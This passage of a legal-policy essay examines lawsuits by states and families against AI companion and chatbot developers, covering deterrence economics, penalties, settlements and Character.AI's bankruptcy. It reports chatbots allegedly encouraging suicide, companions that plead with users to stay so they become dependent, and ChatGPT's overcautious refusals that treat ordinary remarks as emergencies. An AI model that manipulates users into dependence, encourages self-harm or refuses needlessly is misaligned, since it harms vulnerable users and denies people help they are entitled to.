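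The age checks may be the hardest part to carry out. Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but worried that people could get around its parental controls, according to the Daily Journal. In New Mexico, a federal law on children's privacy limits the data that a court can make Meta collect from children under 13, even to establish their age. The law professor Peter Ormerod said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that companies can check ages while protecting privacy, "but it is not easy". The privacy risk would be greater with AI companions, since adults might have to show identification to a company that stores their most intimate conversations.

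### State suits against chatbot developers

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, accusing it of misleading families about the safety of Character.AI. The company settled with Megan Garcia and other families that month, but Kentucky was not a party to the settlement and could continue its suit. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines a claim under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act with one for public nuisance. It also names Sam Altman as a defendant, alleging that he personally chose which features of ChatGPT went into production. The state disclaims any federal claim, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to a federal court.

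Florida argues that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. The complaint cites advertisements in which the chatbot helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and says they did not mention that it can be wrong. It alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged suicides. It also alleges diffuse harms that private plaintiffs seldom plead on their own, claiming that users have lost "critical thinking skills" and that children have become addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion".

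On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages. The suits rest on state consumer protection laws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026), and Montana also relies on its privacy law. The main allegation is again that OpenAI made false safety claims. The states also accuse the company of making users dependent, but most of their examples of harm involve physical danger, such as violence, suicide and bad medical advice.

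*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants rules for the whole industry. The article also notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023, a much larger group than OpenAI faces so far.

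The consumer protection claims avoid several requirements that defeat individual users' lawsuits. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act forbids deception "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". The state does not need a diagnosis, an expert on one user's depression, or a ruling that a chatbot is a product. The user's own choices matter much less. Section 230 should not protect a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims.

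The states still have to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. The company can answer that a phrase like Altman's "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is a boast that nobody takes literally, and that ChatGPT warns users it can make mistakes. Disclosure can also defeat a deception claim, which is particularly important for companions. If a developer said openly that its companion would try to keep people talking, a state could hardly call the prompts deceptive, however many users became dependent.

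A state could argue instead that such prompts are unfair. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Under its 1980 policy statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", which is close to a definition of diffuse harm. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations.

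But the same policy statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A state would therefore do better to emphasise lost sleep, lost working hours and money spent on subscriptions rather than loneliness. It could also use a company's own experiments to show that a farewell prompt kept users talking after they tried to leave, which would help prove that users could not easily avoid the harm.

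A state that wins must then persuade the court to count the violations in a way that produces a meaningful penalty. Iowa allows up to $40,000 for each violation, but its statute says that conduct does not become several violations merely because a company repeats it to more than one person. New Mexico's jury, by contrast, counted children. Suppose that 200,000 of the app's ten million users live in one state and that each has suffered the same $50 of harm:

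| How the developer pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| One user in 10,000 sues and wins | $1,000 |
| A class action recovers every user's loss | $10 million |
| The state wins $5,000 for each user misled | $1 billion |
| The state wins $40,000 for one advertising campaign | $40,000 |

The $1 billion penalty is a hundred times the harm, while the $40,000 penalty is less than one percent of it. Judges can reduce a penalty that is far too large, because the constitutional ban on excessive fines has applied to the states since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), but they cannot raise one above the statutory maximum. States can therefore sue over harm that individuals cannot, but the penalty may have little to do with the amount of harm.

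The nuisance claim in Florida faces more legal obstacles. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeal court rejected a county's nuisance suit against gun makers because it saw the suit as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts. OpenAI can argue that Florida is trying to regulate chatbots the same way. Florida's best reply is that the gun makers had no control over their guns after selling them, while OpenAI takes part in every conversation.

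Even if a state wins, the divorced man may receive nothing, because penalties normally go to the state and Florida's statute excludes claims for personal injury. But a judgment for the state could help him in his own suit. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a federal agency had proved that a company misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court let the shareholders use that finding in their own case without proving it again. If a state proved that the developer of his companion had lied about the companion's safety, he could try to use that finding too, though he would still have to show that the lie had harmed him. The developer could prevent such a finding by settling first without admitting anything, as Meta did in Oakland.

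## Judging whether lawsuits change what developers build

A developer can pay a judgment or a penalty without changing its product, which leaves future users no safer. According to the standard economic theory of deterrence, a developer takes a precaution when it costs less than the liability it would avoid. Judges have used similar reasoning since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand proposed that the barge's owner was careless if taking care would have cost less than the loss from an accident multiplied by its probability.

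The theory works only if developers pay for the harm they cause, and they pay for hardly any of it when few of the people they harm sue.

### A worked example

Suppose a companion app responds with a request to stay whenever users say goodnight. The requests keep people subscribing, but they cause some users to lose sleep and friendships. The figures below are invented.

| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
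| Extra profit from the requests | $6 million |
| Harm to 20,000 users, at $1,000 each | $20 million |
| Harmed users who sue and win (1 in 200) | 100 |
| Damages the developer pays | $100,000 |
| Share of the harm it pays for | 0.5% |

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $14 million a year by keeping the requests, so it would remove them. As things stand, it keeps them and is $5.9 million better off before legal fees. If it spends $20,000 defending each of the 100 suits, its total bill is $2.1 million, most of which goes to its own lawyers, but that is still only about a third of the profit from the requests.

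Punitive damages could make up the difference. The usual economic formula divides the harm by the chance that the developer has to pay for it:

Award needed = $1,000 / 0.005 = $200,000

Each winning plaintiff would therefore need $199,000 in punitive damages on top of $1,000 in compensation. A little over $60,000 per winner would be enough to make the requests unprofitable, ignoring legal fees.

American courts seldom allow such ratios. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. At nine times, the 100 winners would get $10,000 each, and the developer would pay $1 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, which is what the formula requires.

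Courts sometimes allow unusually high punitive damages relative to compensation when the harm is small or hard to detect. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), a federal appeal court let two motel guests bitten by bedbugs keep $186,000 each in punitive damages, 37 times their compensation. Judge Richard Posner reasoned partly that a wrongdoer who often escapes punishment should pay more when caught. But the motel had known about the bugs and kept renting out rooms. A user of an AI companion would need similarly clear evidence that the developer knew about the harm and kept offering the product.

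A state could make up the missing $19.9 million more easily, with a $5,000 penalty for each of 3,980 users. About 1,200 such penalties would make the requests unprofitable. The state would first have to show that the requests, or what the developer said about them, broke the law.

A single $10 million award for a death exceeds all the profit this developer makes from requests that users keep chatting. Private lawsuits therefore give it a strong reason to detect suicidal users but very little reason to let other users end a conversation.

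### What Character.AI and OpenAI have changed

The companies' main changes since August 2025 came amid pressure from several directions.

| Date | Change | Lawsuits beforehand | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | ChatGPT starts suggesting breaks in long sessions | *Garcia*, against Character.AI | Press reports of delusions; the sycophantic update |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | The Raines' suit, 26 August | FTC inquiry; Senate hearing; talks with two attorneys general |
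| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI says it will test new models for emotional reliance | The Raines' suit | FTC inquiry; California's SB 243, signed two weeks earlier |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | *Garcia* and several similar suits | SB 243; FTC inquiry; a Senate bill; press reports |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages | At least nine suits in California | SB 243, in force since 1 January; plans for adult content |
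| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT | The same suits, at least eight of them about GPT-4o | Few people still using it |
| 13 July 2026 | OpenAI widens its alerts to parents | Suits over shootings; Florida's suit | Public criticism after the shootings |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | About two dozen coordinated suits; Florida's suit | California's SB 1119, signed three weeks later |

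It is hard to tell whether lawsuits caused these changes, because several causes were present at once and the company might have made the changes anyway. Deciding whether a companion caused someone's depression poses a similar problem.

### Character.AI's ban on chats with minors

Character.AI restricted sexual conversations with minors in October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company could hardly have designed those restrictions in a day, so it may have been preparing for the suit or for press coverage of Sewell's death.

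Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors came a year later. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company first limited minors to two hours a day and planned to end these chats by 25 November. Harrison Dupré points out in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention the lawsuits. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told the reporter Rachel Metz that the company would eventually have made the change anyway.

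The company's silence about the lawsuits is weak evidence that they had no effect, since plaintiffs could have quoted any admission that they did. The lawsuits also helped prompt the regulators' questions. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states began investigating after the 2024 wrongful death suit. Litigation was therefore probably one cause of the ban, but the ban might have happened without it. The day before the announcement, senators had introduced a bill to bar AI companies from offering companions to minors.

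The changes may also have helped the company settle. When the Garcia settlement became known in January 2026, the plaintiffs' law firm joined Character.AI in a statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety, as AEI reports. Meetali Jain, another of Garcia's lawyers, had been less impressed by the ban, saying it left in place the features that create emotional dependence, for adults as well as children.

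### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI introduced break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued, so their suit cannot have caused the reminders. The suit probably did hasten the parental controls. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* links the controls to a company post of 2 September 2025, one week after the suit, and to well-publicised cases of users in crisis.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped inform the design. Both were then reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, which gave them a kind of influence that no bereaved family had. The controls let parents set quiet hours and switch off ChatGPT's memory, but only after parent and child link their accounts.

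Age prediction had a commercial purpose too. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom. By the time it launched age prediction in January, it was also preparing to allow adult content, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News. A company that wants to offer sexual content to adults needs to identify children whether or not anyone is suing it.

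Lawsuits may not have led OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, despite the timing. OpenAI announced the retirement the day before a San Francisco judge considered whether to coordinate the suits over that model. But OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired several other old models at the same time. It had also tried to withdraw GPT-4o in early August 2025, before the first of those suits. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI left the model available to outside developers, who could still build companions with it.

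In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. Families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia had sued the company earlier that year. Their lawsuits are a plausible cause of the change, but the shooting itself would also have put pressure on OpenAI.

ChatGPT for Teens mostly combined existing tools, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). It also added a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and stronger protections against ChatGPT expressing personal feelings for the user. California's SB 243 requires reminders only every three hours, so it cannot fully explain the 90-minute reminder. OpenAI may have added that reminder in response to the lawsuits, in anticipation of SB 1119, or both.

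An announced safeguard may not work. Common Sense Media, a child safety group that had called the parental controls "a good starting point", tested ChatGPT for Teens that autumn. It found failures in five key areas and judged the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Most of the changes protect minors or people in danger, as the deterrence calculation predicts. The main exceptions are the break reminders and the tests for emotional reliance. These suggest that publicity or its own judgment can lead a company to address milder harm to adults, though neither measure stops a companion from being habit-forming.

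### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Liability also deters a company less when it cannot pay the full judgment. A company with $50 million to lose has the same financial reason to avoid a $50 million judgment as a $500 million one. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

Reports of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing differ on how much the lawsuits mattered. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) mentions legal trouble in its headline, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says the company blamed high development costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, emphasises the company's cash losses. In a court paper quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter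 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". High costs were probably the main cause of the bankruptcy, but expensive lawsuits would have made it harder to find new investors.

Users who have not yet settled may get little. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid for the platform at over $32 million, and Disney is paying $20 million for a licence and other assets. The company owes more than $50 million. Secured lenders normally get paid before people with injury claims, and a bankruptcy court can let a buyer take a business free of most old claims. Bankruptcy also pauses most private suits, though states can usually keep enforcing their consumer protection laws.

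The sale could undo the ban. The Illinois Attorney General and 39 others warned in October that the limits on minors were voluntary, so a new owner could reverse them. SB 1119 will restrict what a new owner can do in California. Elsewhere, a safeguard that a company adopted under pressure may not outlast the company.

### Investors, insurers and internal documents

Lawsuits can influence developers before any verdict. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about their main risks and major legal proceedings. In October 2025, Meta warned that trials over young users "may ultimately result in a material loss". Such warnings have a limited effect because companies warn about almost everything. They matter more when shareholders can sue over them. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as merely possible after it had already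 happened. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to ask how many users are already struggling, though privately held companies do not have to publish annual risk reports.

Insurers could put more direct pressure on developers by charging less for safer designs, but they set premiums according to expected claims. If users who lose sleep and friendships never sue, a developer will not get a discount for stopping its companion from pleading with them to stay.

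Some insurers are declining to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A developer whose policy has such an exclusion must pay damages itself. That should make a rich company more careful, but a small one may be unable to pay. California also forbids insurance against punitive damages, so developers must pay those themselves even if they are insured.

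Plaintiffs can also change a product by forcing its maker to hand over documents. Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her Chevrolet lost power. During her family's lawsuit, an engineer discovered that General Motors had redesigned a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. The family settled confidentially in 2013. General Motors began recalling cars the next year and eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Federal regulators had looked at the problem years earlier and decided against a formal investigation.

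Confidential settlements can hide the same kind of evidence. If Melton's lawyer had not pursued the matter, other drivers might have waited longer for the recall. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars the state's courts from concealing information about a public hazard, but most states have no law that broad. Public settlements can also leave documents hidden. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), the law professor Matthew Lawrence objects that Meta's agreement with the states does not require any real disclosure of harm.

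### Unwanted effects

Fear of liability can make a developer too cautious. A family can show a jury the message that encouraged a death, but people rarely sue over a conversation that a chatbot refused to have, since there is no record of the comfort it would have given. OpenAI has acknowledged a problem with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". TechRadar reports that when a user mentioned that a storm had knocked over his plant, ChatGPT told him to breathe and that he was safe. That reply was harmless, but someone in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot that treats ordinary remarks as emergencies.

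Better detection of danger also means more surveillance. Under OpenAI's parental controls, a small team reviews a teenager's conversations when software detects possible self-harm, and may then alert the parents. An alert might save one teenager's life but expose another to an abusive parent. OpenAI also says it is working out when to contact the emergency services. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its age prediction examines when people are active and how they use ChatGPT. Adults it mistakes for children can correct the error by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking company.

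Stored conversations create further risks. The planned sale of Character.AI includes the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. California and other states objected that the plan had no safeguards for these users (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). As of early December, the sale still awaited a court hearing, according to The News International (2026).

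A developer may also decide it is safer not to study its users. An internal study that finds harm can become the plaintiffs' best exhibit, as Meta's research on people who stopped using Facebook did. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened or blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied. Tort law partly discourages ignorance, because a negligent company is liable for risks it should have known about. But a company that knows about a risk and ignores it may also face punitive damages, so a company that does no research may still be better off. A law that required developers to study dependence and publish the results would remove that advantage.

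Withdrawing a companion can itself be dangerous. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that before Character.AI's ban took effect, a Berkeley bioethics professor asked California to warn parents that losing the chatbots might put some children at risk of self-harm. Jain raised a similar concern. Character.AI reduced access gradually, which seems wiser than cutting it off overnight. Adults can be attached too, as some GPT-4o users were, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

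Lawsuits can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and age checks over hundreds of millions of users. Some users may turn to developers that American courts can hardly reach. A court can order a foreign company that serves Americans to pay damages, but collecting the money may be impossible if the company has no assets in the United States. Kirk and colleagues made an open model more eager for a relationship, and an anonymous developer could do the same. A successful lawsuit could make teenagers worse off if many of them move from a supervised app to an unsupervised one. Nobody has reliable figures on how many have done so.

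### Research on product liability and safety

Researchers have studied the effects of product liability for decades, though not yet for chatbots. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that lawsuits often add little to safety because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators forbid them. They rely mainly on studies of three industries:

- Small aircraft: manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents did not fall any faster than before.
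- Cars: a study of the years 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect on deaths. In five case studies of particular dangers, manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputations.
- Whooping cough vaccine: lawsuits over a combined childhood vaccine rose from about two a year to 217, and the vaccine stayed the same.

They also estimate that lawyers and other legal expenses cost more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

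These studies could miss small improvements, and regulation was changing during the same years. The car study also found that lawsuits may have sped up some improvements, partly through bad publicity. Similarly, a lawsuit against Character.AI attracted regulators' attention.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that this evidence falls far short of showing that liability is useless. They also object that product liability has a purpose besides efficiency, which is to let injured people hold a company to account for wronging them. Garcia might value that even if her suit had not changed the product. Polinsky and Shavell answer that their scepticism is still justified. Their original article leaves fairness out of its calculation, so the two sides partly disagree about what courts are for.

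Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can encourage both useful and useless precautions. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that limiting doctors' liability cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 percent without a substantial increase in deaths or complications, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had led to wasteful treatment. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals generally became more common after states capped malpractice damages.

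High liability can also discourage new products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts find it harder to judge novel risks than familiar ones, so they may penalise an innovation that is safer overall. An earlier study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability was associated with more research and development by manufacturers, while very high liability was associated with less.

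Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI companions than for aircraft. Pilots avoid planes that crash, but a user may spend more time and money on a companion because it is habit-forming, so developers can profit from the feature that does the harm. Chatbots are also much less regulated than aircraft. By Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning, both facts strengthen the case for liability. Their point about legal costs is just as strong for companions, though, and it is overwhelming for someone with a $1,000 injury.

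### Lawsuits compared with regulation

In a 1984 article, Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they can escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. The second and third favour regulating AI companions, as Character.AI's bankruptcy and the worked example show. The first is less clear, because developers know far more than legislators about how their models behave, which favours liability, but may not know what happens to users after they log off.

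Regulators can ask for information before anyone can prove an injury. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companions and limit their effects on children. A plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting such information. But a plaintiff's lawyer may examine one company's documents more closely than a busy agency would, as the Melton case shows.

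Litigation has not clearly been faster than legislation. California's legislature passed SB 243 less than a year after it was introduced in January 2025. The Raines sued in August 2025, and more than 15 months later no jury had heard their case. But filing a suit can by itself bring a quick response, as OpenAI's parental controls suggest.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) prefers general tort law to rules written for a particular technology. He argues that legislators can't predict how AI will develop, that large companies will shape the rules in their favour, and that agencies are slow to update them. SB 243 gives some support to this view, since its drafters removed the duty that would have helped dependent adults most. But companies can also shape the rules they accept in a settlement. Lawrence calls Meta's agreement with the states a "Trojan horse" that favours self-regulation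 and could keep out new platforms with less addictive designs.

A safety rule protects every user it applies to, including those who would never sue, but it covers only the dangers its drafters listed. Negligence law can cover a manipulative feature that nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote the rule, provided that someone has an injury worth suing over. The divorced man gets little protection from either, because he is too old for the mandatory break reminders and the developer has almost nothing to fear from his lawsuit.
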